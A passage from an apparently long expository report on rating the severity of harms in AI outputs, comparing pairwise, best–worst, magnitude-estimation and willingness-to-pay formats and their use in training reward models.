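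Comparisons measure how consistently raters judge one harm worse than another, not how much worse it is. Nearly everyone will call instructions for a nerve agent worse than an insult, and nearly everyone will call the theft of $11 worse than the theft of $10. Comparisons can't recover the size of either gap, although the first is enormous and the second trivial. Raters are most likely to be unanimous about large differences, so the missing sizes are often the ones that matter most for penalties. Comparisons can also mislead when raters disagree. A leaked medical record and a broken finger might split raters evenly because some of them care more about privacy, and a model fitted to their choices would give the two harms the same severity even if no rater thought them equal.

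Adding outputs of intermediate severity partly helps. If a batch contains many outputs between W and Z, and raters sometimes disagree about neighbouring ones, the small distances between neighbours add up to a finite total. But that total counts the barely distinguishable steps between W and Z. Stevens found that scales built from confusions are roughly logarithmic, so the total would probably greatly understate the ratio between W and Z. More raters would not fix this, because ordinal information alone provably cannot settle how many mild harms equal one grave harm.

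### The most and the least severe of four

Best–worst scaling collects more information per screen than paired comparison. A rater sees a small set of items, usually four, and marks only the most severe and the least severe. If the set is W, X, Y and Z, and the rater marks Z as most severe and W as least, we know the order of five of the six pairs, all except X and Y.

The usual score for an item is the share of its appearances in which raters marked it most severe minus the share in which they marked it least severe. If an output appears 48 times, and raters mark it most severe 30 times and least severe 6 times, its score is (30 − 6) / 48 = 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1.

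The best-known evidence for best–worst scaling comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, which tested sentiment rather than harm. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, using either a nine-level scale or best–worst scaling. Both methods used the same total number of answers, 20 per term. The researchers randomly split each set of answers in half, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two rankings. Over 100 such splits, the average correlation was .98 for best–worst scaling and .95 for the rating scale.

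The gap widened with fewer answers. Best–worst scaling reached a correlation of .95 with three answers per term in each half, whereas the rating scale needed ten. The gap also widened for difficult phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was .79 for best–worst scaling and .17 for the rating scale. Individual workers were not very consistent on the rating scale either. When they saw 180 of the terms again, minutes or days later, they changed 37 percent of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 points.

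These figures treat one best–worst answer as equal to one rating, although the best–worst rater reads four items and makes two choices. In *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), four trained linguists spent about 60 seconds on each set of four sentences and 25 seconds on each sentence they sorted into categories. At those speeds, three best–worst answers per item would take 180 seconds and ten ratings would take 250, so best–worst scaling would reach the same reliability in about a quarter less time, instead of 70 percent less. The saving could disappear for AI outputs that run to several paragraphs, since raters would have to read four of them at a time.

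Best–worst scaling is probably more reliable than ranking partly because people pick only the best and worst items and don't have to order the ones in between. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) asked about 100 people to rank ten life values, such as security and tradition, by importance, then rank them again minutes later. Another 100 did best–worst scaling twice. The agreement between a person's two lists (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) averaged .47 for ranking and .69 for best–worst scaling. People who ranked the values changed their choice for sixth place 81 percent of the time, but for first place only 54 percent. Best–worst scaling took longer, at 8.6 minutes against 4.6 for ranking.

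### What best–worst scores leave out

Best–worst scaling avoids private units for the same reason as pairs do, but its scores cannot preserve large ratios. Consider a batch of insults that also contains one request for a nerve agent and one for a homemade firework. Raters will mark each request as the most severe item in nearly every set it appears in, unless the two happen to meet, so both will score close to 1. Some researchers stretch the ends of the scale with a logarithm. Hollis and Westbury (2018), in *When is best-worst best?*, use

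log[(1 + s) / (1 − s)]

for an item with score s. When raters mark an item most severe every time, s is 1 and the formula has no finite value, just as the Bradley–Terry distance has none for a unanimous pair.

The scores also have no fixed zero. Raters pick one "most severe" and one "least severe" item from every set, so if all items appear equally often, the scores in a batch average zero, whether the batch contains polite replies or weapons recipes. *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* (2021) gives an advertising example, in which a firm that scores slogans this way learns which one people like best, but not whether any of them is acceptable. A developer who wants to remove unsafe outputs needs to ask another question, such as whether the rater would allow the output at all.

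Glenn and colleagues point out that comparison scores mean something only within the batch that produced them. When more outputs arrive, a developer has to compare them with the old ones before putting both on one scale. Glenn and colleagues also found that the method works poorly for rare harms. In their company's data, 452 of 4,224 sentences contained bias. If a developer drew sets of four at random from such data, about 64 percent would contain no biased sentence, and raters would have to choose the worst of four harmless ones.

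### Asking for any number

Of the five formats, only magnitude estimation has raters judge ratios directly, and its open-ended numbers let them express a ratio of 1,000. But it doesn't prevent compression or anchoring, and without a modulus, each rater may also use a different unit.

People find it hard to rate things with open-ended numbers. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 600 crowd workers judge ten famous paintings in three ways: with one to five stars, with any positive whole number, and by choosing between the paintings in all 45 pairs. Each worker then saw the three rankings their own answers implied, without labels, and said which best matched their taste. Excluding ties, 243 preferred the ranking from pairs, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from open-ended numbers. Open-ended numbers also took the most time per question. Many workers wrote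 that they struggled to choose a scale and adjust it because they had to remember all their earlier numbers.

The test was uneven, because the ranking from pairs drew on 45 answers and each of the others on ten. It also tested only the order of the paintings, so it did not measure the ability to express ratios, which is the reason for using magnitude estimation.

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, reached a more favourable result by giving raters a reference. They tested the quality of chatbot replies, not harm, using 50 conversations and a separate group of 40 crowd workers for each of four formats. Two groups scored three replies from 0 to 999 relative to a reply written by a person. The human reply always had the value 100 for one of these groups, while a formula set its value for each conversation for the other. Of the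 remaining two groups, one used a six-level scale and the other ranked the replies from best to worst.

| Format | Consistency, readability | Consistency, coherence | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number relative to a fixed 100 | .95 | .92 | 42.8 |
| Number relative to a computed value | .83 | .81 | 43 |
| Six-level scale | .75 | .83 | 33 |
| Order from best to worst | .75 | .80 | 32.5 |

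The fixed reference came out well ahead, although its .95 for readability was the only figure that was not statistically significant by the paper's test. The computed reference was no better than the six-level scale for coherence. Raters may have agreed so closely under the fixed reference partly because they all saw the same 100 and stayed near it. Ratings of readability and coherence, which are different qualities, correlated at only .10 on the six-level scale but at .79 with the fixed reference and .77 with the computed one. Santhanam and Shaikh suggest anchoring as a likely factor in this result. A developer who asks raters to score a harm's severity and likelihood against a reference might get nearly the same number for both.

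Santhanam and Shaikh's timings differ from those of Glenn and colleagues, whose raters took far longer to compare items than to categorize them. A plausible reason is that Santhanam and Shaikh's raters saw three replies to the same conversation in every format, so ranking them required no extra reading.

Hollis and Westbury's comparison avoids the problem of private units because it uses age, an open-ended number with a familiar unit. In earlier research, people had estimated the age at which they learned each of a long list of words. Hollis and Westbury collected best–worst judgments of when about 1,000 of those words were learned, then tested how well each set of data predicted how quickly other people recognise the words. The best–worst scores accounted for 44 percent of the variation in recognition times and the estimated ages for 35 percent. But neither set was significantly better at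 matching four other sources on when children actually learn words, which included vocabulary tests and parents' reports. Unlike the ordinary estimates, best–worst scores also don't give the age at which a word was learned.

### Evidence from harmful language

Comparisons of harm can be about as reliable as these other judgments. In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) had 725 crowd workers judge the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments. Workers saw four comments at a time and marked the most and the least offensive. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, which gave 48 judgments per comment. When the researchers split the answers in half and scored the comments separately from each half, the scores correlated at .88 and the rankings at .86.

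Achieving that reliability took 12 completed screens for every comment in the dataset, whereas a category scale with six raters would need six shorter ones. Hada and colleagues did not collect ordinary ratings of the same comments, so their result does not show that best–worst scaling beats a rating scale for offensive language. They argue that people who have just read several vicious comments may stop noticing moderately offensive ones, but can still tell which of two comments is worse. They also regard disagreement about similar comments as useful, because it gives those comments similar scores. That holds when the comments really are similar, but disagreement about what counts as offensive also produces similar scores.

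Glenn and colleagues obtained a split-half correlation of .84 for best–worst judgments of 107 sentences from messages in which employees praise a colleague, with remarks such as "You're a great engineer for a woman!" Their annotators had also sorted the sentences into categories of bias, and the share of annotators who saw any bias in a sentence correlated at .72 with its best–worst score. Because the best–worst task took about 4.5 times as long overall, Glenn and colleagues recommend collecting categories from several people and keeping every answer. This gives a rough order quickly, but the share of people who notice a harm is a poor measure of how severe it is, and it can't be used to rank sentences that all four annotators flag.

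The most direct comparison of formats for rating harm is *Annotating Hate Speech* (Poletto, Basile and colleagues, 2019). At least three crowd workers judged each of 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in three formats: a yes/no question, a five-level scale from +1 (positive) to −3 (open incitement), and best–worst scaling. The yes/no question and the scale cost about the same, but the scale took twice as long. Best–worst scaling cost the most and took the longest. The crowdsourcing platform reported full agreement on about 70 percent of tweets for yes/no, 25 percent for the scale and 40 percent for best–worst scaling. Poletto and colleagues warn against comparing these figures, since two people agree by chance much more often when there are only two answers.

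Poletto and colleagues therefore compared the formats by how well each set of answers trained a simple hate-speech classifier. They used F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over hateful and non-hateful tweets. The best scores were .644 for best–worst scaling, .627 for yes/no questions and .594 for the rating scale. They take this as support for best–worst scaling, but its advantage is small and depends on the cutoff for calling a tweet hateful. A cutoff of 0 on the best–worst scores labelled more than 40 percent of tweets hateful and gave the .644, while a cutoff of 0.75 labelled under 4 percent hateful and gave .518. The yes/no answers labelled 16 percent hateful. A classifier learns more easily from many examples of both kinds, so the F1 scores reflect the choice of cutoff as well as the quality of the answers.

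Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, ran a public contest to rank comments by the severity of their toxicity. Expert raters saw two comments at a time and marked the more harmful one by their own standards, and the majority's choice became the label. The validation data contains about 30,000 pairs. In *Which one is more toxic?* (Das, Saha and Das, 2022), a combination of five models matched the raters' choices 80.7 percent of the time on the test data, and the contest winner reached 81.4 percent.

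Das and colleagues then examined the 100 validation pairs on which their best single model contradicted the label most strongly. They blamed the label in 68 cases and the model in 3, and considered the two comments equally toxic in the other 29. These counts can't be used as an error rate for the dataset, because they picked the most extreme disagreements and judged their own model. But the 29 ties show how a forced choice can mislead when harms are equal, because raters have to pick one comment and the label may then record a difference that none of them saw.

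Majority voting gives a pair that splits raters two to one the same label as a pair on which everyone agrees. This discards the difference that the Bradley–Terry model requires to calculate how far apart two harms are in severity. Developers should therefore store every rater's choice.

Das and colleagues also had to convert older datasets with yes/no labels into severity scores to train their models. They chose a weight for each label, including 12 for severe toxicity, 8 for a threat and 6 for an insult, and added up the weights for each comment. Models in the contest were judged only on which comment in a pair they scored higher, so a model could do well even if a threat is really a hundred times as bad as an insult.

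### Matching the format to the use

None of these experiments included harms ranging from an insult to a mass-casualty weapon, so their reliability figures may not apply to a scale that wide. Choosing a format by reliability also favours those that collect less information. Raters can agree almost perfectly on the order of harms without showing a developer how large each penalty should be. Developers should first identify which formats provide the information they need for training, then use reliability to choose among them.

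A project can also combine formats and use the most demanding one for only some outputs. Raters might give every output a severity level, compare outputs that share a level, and assign open-ended numbers to a small sample that spans the range. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators already do the first two.

| Use of the ratings | Format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or blocking outputs past a threshold | Category scale with described levels | Place a boundary between levels at the threshold |
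| Training a reward model to prefer the less harmful answer | Pairwise comparison | Store every choice and allow ties |
| Finely ordering a fixed batch of similar harms | Best–worst scaling | Remove harmless outputs first, and do not compare scores between batches |
| Quickly ordering a large batch | 0–100 slider | Do not treat the scores as ratios |
| Setting penalties in proportion to harm, or comparing average harm between models | Magnitude estimation with a modulus | Test for compression before using the numbers |
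| Checking an autograder | The autograder's own scale, plus some pairs | Hide its scores until the rater has answered |

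## Giving raters a shared unit

Raters who can answer with any positive number need a common unit before a developer can combine their ratings. The simplest way to provide one is a modulus, which here is an output whose number the developer fixes for all raters. A developer can also show several reference cases, tie the levels of a scale to observable facts, or train raters with feedback until they use numbers the same way.

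### One reference item

Suppose the modulus has severity Sₘ and the developer assigns it the number M. A rater whose ratings follow the power function will then give an item of severity S the rating

R = M × (S / Sₘ)ᵃ.

A modulus removes the private unit k, because every rater has to give the modulus the same number, but the exponent a, which measures compression, remains. In the invented example, a modulus makes rater B's numbers identical to rater A's, but rater C's ratings still grow with the square root of severity.

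| Output | Raters A and B, either modulus | Rater C, with X fixed at 10 | Rater C, with Z fixed at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| X | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Y | 100 | 32 | 316 |
| Z | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

C compresses equally in both columns, but which ratings are wrong depends on the modulus. With X as the modulus, C's rating of Z is a tenth of A's. With Z as the modulus, C rates W 32 times too high. Raters with different exponents agree best near the modulus, so a developer who mainly needs a cutoff should choose a modulus close to it. If the whole range matters equally, the best modulus is at the geometric midpoint of the range. A modulus with a severity of 32 would keep A and C within a factor of 5.6 of each other on all four outputs.

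Raters follow the formula only roughly. In *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*, Zwislocki and Goodman (1980) describe an experiment in which nine people judged the loudness of tones. The modulus, a tone assigned the number 10, was quiet in one round and louder in others. For tones louder than the modulus, people kept to the ratios it implied. For much quieter tones, their answers drifted towards the same numbers whichever modulus was used, and these were close to the numbers other people gave with no modulus. If harm raters behave similarly, a severe harm used as the modulus will do little to standardise ratings of mild harms such as insults.

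People can also forget the modulus. In another experiment that Zwislocki and Goodman review, participants learned at the start that a certain tone was a 10. The tone came up again several times without its number, and by the end participants rated it 2.08 on average. A labelling project should therefore keep the modulus and its number on every screen. It can also occasionally ask raters to score the same output without showing its number, since a rater who no longer gives it the assigned number has gone back to a private unit.

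Zwislocki and Goodman's explanation is that people have a natural scale for matching numbers to sensations, perhaps learned from counting. Groups of nine and ten people in two laboratories, working without a modulus, gave nearly the same median numbers to the same tones. Medians can agree even when individuals differ widely, so this result doesn't show that private units are rare. But it suggests having pilot raters rate the reference item freely, then setting M near their median so that the modulus fits their habits.

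The modulus should be an item whose severity raters agree on. A rater who thinks it is twice as bad as other raters do will score every other output half as high as they do, so disagreement about the modulus affects ratings across the entire dataset. A leaked medical record would be a poor choice because people value privacy so differently. The theft of a stated sum, or a single injury with a known recovery time, would be safer. Even a good modulus won't prevent every reversal, as the bicycle theft in the American crime survey showed.

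### Several reference cases

A second reference case lets a developer influence the exponent as well as the unit. If the instructions fix W at 1 and Z at 1,000, rater C can't keep reporting square roots without contradicting one of those values. C still has to decide where X and Y belong, so more reference cases between W and Z help.

Legal reformers have considered how to write such cases, because jurors face a similar problem when they award money for pain and suffering. *Reforming General Damages* (Sanders, 2008) reviews their proposals, which range from a fixed sum for each type of injury to example injuries with dollar values that jurors may ignore. In one proposal, each example describes how severe the injury is, the victim's age or life expectancy, the pain, the activities the victim can no longer do, and how long these effects last. It leaves out who was responsible so that blame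 does not affect the value. Sanders adds that an example needs enough detail to be useful but no features that make it unusual.

These rules suit AI outputs well. A developer could choose five or six outputs spread across the range, state who would suffer what from each and for how long, leave out the user's motives, and have a separate panel assign the numbers. Sanders prefers fairly strict ranges with an exception for extraordinary cases. The equivalent for a labelling project is a button that lets raters flag an output unlike any of the chosen ones.

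Michael Saks and colleagues tested this kind of guidance on mock jurors in 1997. Some jurors saw the average award in similar cases, the range that contained 80 percent of those awards, or both. Others saw four example awards, only a maximum, or no guidance. Bavli and Mozer (2019) summarise the results in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*. Awards varied less among jurors who saw the examples or the range, with or without the average, and the typical award changed little or not at all. Showing only a maximum sometimes made awards larger and more variable.

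Bavli and Mozer then ran a larger trial, with about 5,500 people recruited online. Each participant read about either a driver who suffered brain damage because a carmaker had concealed faulty airbags, or a young mother dying of cancer caused by industrial waste. Most also saw awards from supposedly similar cases, as an average, a range or a list of five. The researchers had based these figures on a pilot study but made some deliberately misleading. In the airbag case, for example, they cut the average from $1 million to $100,000. Seeing these awards reduced error in every version, including the misleading ones, and the format generally made no significant difference.

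In several comparisons, mostly in the cancer case, guidance widened the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of awards. Bavli and Mozer attribute this to the figures they showed, some of which ran from $200,000 to $15 million. People who would have given moderate awards apparently felt free to go higher or lower after seeing such a range. Each reference case for harm needs a single value, or at most a narrow range.

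### Agreeing on an arbitrary standard

The main objection to guidance of this kind is that people agree because they copy it. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argued that if past awards are arbitrary, juries that follow them will treat similar cases alike but get them all wrong. Bavli and Mozer reply that even misleading guidance reduced error in their experiment.

The researchers' measure of error makes that test easy to pass. They treat the median unguided award as correct and square each juror's distance from it, which gives enormous awards most of the weight. Without guidance, the typical error in the airbag case was about $12 million, although the median award in the pilot study was only $1 million. If every juror had awarded nothing, the error would have been about $1 million, which would count as a great improvement. Guidance also reduced error when the researchers used absolute distances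 and capped awards at $5 million, so a few extreme jurors do not explain the whole effect. But severity ratings used as penalties need to have the right ratios, and a value ten times too low is a large error even if every rater agrees on it.

The objection is weak against a single modulus because any unit is arbitrary. Calling a stolen bicycle 10 instead of 100 misleads nobody if every rater does the same. With several reference cases, raters also copy the ratios between them, and those can be wrong. If a developer fixes W at 1 and Z at 30, raters who fit their numbers to both will adopt an exponent of about 0.49. They will agree closely with one another but, like rater C, understate how much worse Z is than W by a factor of more than 30.

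Reference values therefore need supporting evidence. The panel that sets them should choose values before any member sees a proposed number, because a suggested value would anchor their judgments. It also helps to keep a small group of raters who never see the reference cases. If they rank new outputs in a different order from the other raters, the cases have changed the other raters' opinions about harm as well as their use of numbers.

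### Levels defined by facts

Raters don't have to copy anyone's sense of proportion if the levels of a scale are defined by something they can count. Suppose the levels of a scale for lethal harms begin at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. A rater who reads a plan that would kill 300 people chooses the third level, whatever their private unit and however small the step from 100 to 1,000 feels to them. Such a scale corrects both k and the exponent. To build one, a developer chooses which facts define the levels, spaces the boundaries by a constant ratio, and decides what raters should do when two facts imply different levels. Money lost and the number of people affected can work in the same way. Reversibility is harder to use because it has no natural count, and harms as different as a scar and a death are both permanent.

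MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a factual approach to AI harms that have already happened. A language model reads reports in a public database of AI incidents and gives each incident one of five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in each of 13 categories. Ten categories come from an earlier taxonomy, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation. According to MIT, the model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other.

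Rating harms in separate categories doesn't give them a common unit. A developer who wants one penalty for each output still has to decide whether the fourth level of psychological harm is as bad as the fourth level of financial harm. Adding up the levels would assume that they are equally bad, but having the same name or number doesn't make them so.

Harms that nobody counts tend to end up at the bottom of such a scale. In the MIT tracker, Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type, so an unreported harm gets the same rating as no harm. The tracker also leaves out diffuse harms, such as the loss of jobs across an industry, because it rates one incident at a time. Raters of AI outputs face the same difficulty, since a slightly misleading answer about a vaccine may deserve the lowest level on its own but still do great damage if a model gives it to ten million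 people. A developer can correct for this by multiplying severity by frequency, but only if the lowest level stands for an amount above zero.

An easily counted fact can also be a poor measure of harm. Sanders describes a study of Californian malpractice verdicts in which awards for economic loss averaged $32,000 when an infant died and $7.4 million when an infant survived with serious injuries. A severity scale based on money lost would score the death more than 200 times lower. In the same study, men's economic losses averaged about 4.5 times women's, but men's awards for pain and other non-economic harm were only about 1.2 times as high. Economic loss covers a victim's treatment, support and lost earnings, which are often a bad guide to how much the victim has suffered.

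One way to rate a harm that can't be counted, such as humiliation, is to have raters compare it with countable examples at each severity level. This relies on personal judgment again, so the developer should mark those ratings and analyse them separately. Leaving the harm out would also be a judgment, because it would treat the severity as zero.

Factual levels are also harder to apply to outputs than to incident reports, because a report describes what happened, while a rater who reads instructions for making a poison has to imagine what would happen. One rater may picture a failed attempt and another a mass poisoning in a crowded station, and they will choose different levels even if they agree about the value of every life. The rating instructions should specify the scenario, such as the user following the answer and succeeding, and ask about likelihood in a separate question.

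### Training raters with feedback

Psychologists in Canada developed constrained scaling, a method that trains people to use numbers in the same way. *Constrained scaling* (West, 1996) describes how people learn a response scale on one set of items, with feedback, and then apply it to different items without feedback. West reasoned that healthy people probably hear the same tone in much the same way, so much of the variation in their ratings must come from how they use numbers.

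In a typical session, a participant plays a tone, rates its loudness on a numbered slider, and then sees the correct number. The experimenters calculate the correct numbers from a power function with an exponent of 0.6. After some practice, training tones with feedback alternate with new sounds or lights without feedback, to keep reminding the participant of the scale. When people give a new item a 10, they mean it seems as strong as the tone they have learned to call 10.

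Ward, Baumann and colleagues (2015), in *Achieving across-laboratory replicability in psychophysical scaling*, ran the procedure in three Canadian laboratories and one in Japan. They compared the results of these and earlier experiments using the procedure with results from ordinary magnitude estimation.

| Variation in exponents | Ordinary magnitude estimation | Constrained scaling |
|---|---|---|
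| Between people, standard deviation divided by mean | 0.19 to 0.45 | 0.045 to 0.10 |
| Between people, highest divided by lowest | 1.6 to 6.0 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Between experiments, standard deviation divided by mean | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Between experiments, highest divided by lowest | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The figures for differences between people come from earlier, longer experiments. The figures for differences between experiments compare ordinary judgments of one standard tone with constrained judgments of a tone that participants had not trained on. The new results look slightly better than they should because Ward and colleagues left out sessions in which a person's answers followed the loudness of the tones too loosely. This removed 19 percent of the sessions with new tones in the half-hour version of the procedure and 7 percent in the one-hour version. But the exponents from ordinary experiments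 differ too much for these exclusions to explain the improvement.

Participants apparently don't just reproduce the trained exponent whatever they are judging. Eight people who had trained on tones then rated the brightness of lights, and each produced an exponent near 0.3, about what Stevens had found without any training. In another experiment, people used the trained scale to rate how happy they would be to win between $50 and $1 million. Their exponents for the tones stayed between 0.48 and 0.61, but those for money ranged from 0.06 to 0.39. The person with the lowest money exponent would need about 100,000 times as much money to be twice as happy, and the person with the highest would need about six times as much.

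Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that the method removes differences in how people use numbers while keeping real differences in what they feel, which is what a developer would want for harm ratings. The experiment can't fully establish this, because staying accurate on tones shows only that people remembered the scale for tones. Some may still have been unsure what it means for a lottery win to be as strong as a sound.

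### Could harm raters be trained this way?

Harm has no physical measure, but constrained scaling needs one only for the training items. Raters could learn the scale on tones or lights and then use it for AI outputs. *Cognition and Psychological Scaling* (Boring, 2004) extended the method this way in 15 small experiments, including some on the value of money and the visual appeal of web pages. For web pages, constrained scaling was more sensitive to differences than magnitude estimation.

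The range of harms is a more serious obstacle. The trained scale runs from about 1.6 for a quiet tone to 100 for a very loud one, a ratio of 64, so W and Z would not both fit on it. Training also can't impose any exponent a developer likes. When experimenters taught a steeper scale with an exponent of 0.9, participants only reached 0.75, even with feedback on every tone. Boring also found that the range of the items affects people's answers in constrained scaling, as it does in ordinary magnitude estimation. Many raters would also find it absurd to be asked which sound is as loud as a forged ticket is harmful.

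Training on harms avoids the strange comparison, but someone then has to supply the correct answers. Boring found that items with known distances between them trained people better than items with only a known order, so training will probably work less well if the developer knows only the order of the examples. Accident reports that differ in the number of deaths would provide distances. Raters could learn to give 300 deaths a number three times as high as 100 deaths, and then rate outputs that involve fraud or harassment. They would be learning the developer's view that every death counts equally, which is defensible as long as the developer states it openly.

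This training would be simple to test. Half the raters would train and half would not, and both groups would then rate the same new outputs. The training has worked if the trained raters agree more closely on amounts and both groups still put the outputs in the same order. Whether the training is practical may depend on how long it takes. Boring found that one training item for every test item worked best, so a rater who judges 200 outputs would also have to judge 200 practice items. Judging a tone takes about ten seconds, but judging an AI output can take a minute or two.

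### Converting levels into amounts

A developer can also have raters use a simple scale and convert their ratings afterwards, as the punitive-damages researchers did when they turned punishment ratings into dollars. For AI outputs, this could work as follows.

1. Raters give every output a level from 0 to 6, with a described example at each level.
2. The developer selects perhaps 60 outputs that cover all the levels and the main types of harm.
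3. A separate panel judges how many times worse each of these is than a modulus.
4. The developer fits a curve that links the average level of an output to the panel's median amount, using 40 of the outputs, and tests it on the other 20.
5. The developer applies the curve to the whole dataset and stores the original level beside each amount.

Sunstein and colleagues suggest that a jury could rank its case among a set of example cases instead of using levels. Human raters could do the same for AI training, without seeing any numbers they could copy.

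The choice of panel depends on what the developer thinks is wrong with ordinary raters' numbers. Sunstein and colleagues make a similar distinction for courts. If the only problem is that a dozen people give unpredictable amounts, the conversion data can come from a large sample of the population, whose median is stable. If people in general can't translate their judgments into amounts sensibly, a larger sample won't help, and judges or administrators should do the translating. For AI harms, toxicologists, fraud investigators and doctors might fill that role. They know more about consequences than the public does, but they have no special authority on how many frauds equal one death. A developer could therefore have experts estimate the consequences and a public panel decide how much each one counts. The developer's own staff could do both jobs more cheaply, but the company would then be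 deciding how serious its own model's mistakes are.

The shape of the curve matters as much as the data. Suppose the panel finds that an output at level 6 is 1,000 times as bad as one at level 1. A power function, like the one used for the dollar awards, could reasonably be drawn through both points, but so could a curve that multiplies the amount by the same factor at each level.

| Level | Power function | Constant factor |
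|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 |
| 3 | 69 | 16 |
| 4 | 209 | 63 |
| 5 | 495 | 251 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At level 3, the power function gives more than four times the amount. The panel therefore has to judge outputs at every level, including the middle ones. One curve may not be enough, because the panel may give larger amounts to violent outputs than to privacy violations at the same level.

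Unlike an error in one rater's label, an error in the curve affects every label converted with it. If the panel's amounts are all twice as high as they should be, the ratios between them are still correct, and only comparisons with something outside the scale, such as helpfulness, are wrong. If the panel compresses the range of amounts, the ratios are wrong too, and a developer comparing model versions P and Q may again choose P, the version with the rare disasters. An autograder trained on the converted amounts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would have learned the same curve.

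Converting levels to amounts also magnifies ordinary disagreement between raters. With the constant-factor curve, a rating that is one level too high gives an amount four times too high. If the curve was fitted to average levels, the ratings should be averaged before they are converted. For example, if two raters give an output levels 2 and 4, their average of 3 converts to 16, but converting each rating first and then averaging gives about 33.

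The developer can estimate part of the uncertainty by drawing random samples from the panel, fitting a new curve to each, and checking whether the choice between P and Q changes. This accounts for chance differences between panels but not for a bias that most of the panel shares. The stored levels are the best protection against such a bias, because if the developer later gets better conversion data, they can recalculate every amount without paying anyone to rate the outputs again.

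## Asking for trade-offs in money or in numbers of harms

Many people find it hard to say how many times worse one harm is than another, but they may find it easier to say what they would give up to avoid each one. Economists ask people how much they would pay for an improvement, and health researchers ask how many cases of an illness are as bad as a given number of deaths. Raters already know dollars and cases as units, so these questions need no modulus, but the answers can still be out of proportion to the harm.

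### Why the order of answers is not enough

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the clearest use of open-ended numbers in training language models. They prove that no training method based only on ordinal comparisons can always find the model a developer would prefer, however many comparisons it has.

The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the correct dose of a drug where Model 2 gives a dangerous one, and Model 2 writes a slightly better birthday message. A hospital and a greeting-card company both want the correct dose and the better message, so their raters would make the same choice on each prompt. But the hospital prefers Model 1 overall, and the card company prefers Model 2. A training method that uses only the raters' choices gets identical data from both customers, so it must select the same model for both, and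 one of them gets the wrong model. More comparisons would not help, because the two customers agree on every comparison.

The theorem describes what can go wrong. Comparisons are enough when one model is better on every prompt, but real training involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average fit improved, but the final model fit 27 percent of the comparisons worse than at the start. The data contained no information about which comparisons mattered least.

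### Fitting rewards to dollar amounts

Their remedy is to ask for willingness to pay. A labeler picks the better of two answers and enters the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns scores that make the following sum as small as possible over all pairs:

Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²,

where x is the prompt, y the worse answer, y′ the better answer and w the amount. If a labeler would pay $5 and the two scores differ by 3, the squared error is 4. It falls to zero when the scores differ by exactly 5.

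Squaring the errors gives large amounts much more influence. Predicting $90 for a $100 improvement adds 100 to the sum, while predicting $0 for a $1 improvement adds only 1. With harm ratings, this would make the reward model focus on the most harmful outputs, which is mostly desirable, but it would also let one careless entry of $10,000 outweigh thousands of careful ones.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method finds the preferred model if the data cover every prompt and answer. The proof assumes that the value of a model is the sum of the values of its answers, and that an extra dollar always matters equally to the person paying. The second assumption is reasonable for small sums but not for grave harms. A labeler who would pay $20 to prevent one poisoning can't pay $20 million to prevent a million of them, so limited income makes the gap between the two answers too small. A developer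 could avoid this by asking labelers how much of a public or company budget they would spend.

Multiplying every amount by the same number doesn't change which model is chosen, so exaggeration doesn't affect the result if all labelers offer, for example, three times what they would really pay. For the same reason, Whitfill and Slocum can divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

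### What the dollar labels improved

Their dataset contains more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and from a collection of conversations published by Anthropic. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, earned about $15 an hour. They reported that entering an amount took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing an answer. For part of the data, the labelers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement fixed at 1 (a modulus) instead of in dollars.

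Each pair used for training had only one labeler. On a small separate set, the labelers' answers matched about 67 percent of the time.

The amounts look sensible in the examples. For a question about common data structures, one answer was a full list and the other was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. The labeler valued the better answer at 6.34. Two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family" differed by only 0.13.

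To test whether the amounts were more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on them and another on the ordinal choices, then compared both models' score gaps with the amounts for new pairs. The model trained on amounts had a 55.92 percent lower mean squared error, so the amounts contain a learnable pattern that the ordinal choices do not. The amounts' proportions could still be wrong, since a model could learn consistently compressed amounts just as well.

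In the most direct test of proportions, labelers valued the differences between two models on three prompts and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.27 percent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29 percent. In the 48 cases where the methods favoured different models, training on amounts was correct 91.67 percent of the time and DPO 33.33 percent. These add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as correct when the labeler had no preference. The amounts still predicted people's preferences when added together, which is encouraging, but three prompts are few and the labelers may have wanted to be consistent with the amounts they had just entered.

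In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the exact difference in value between answers. Training on these differences produced an average reward 50 percent higher than training only on the ranking of the answers. This is a good estimate of the gain from exact differences, but the differences people report are not exact.

The third experiment used the real labels to train Mistral-7B, a small language model.

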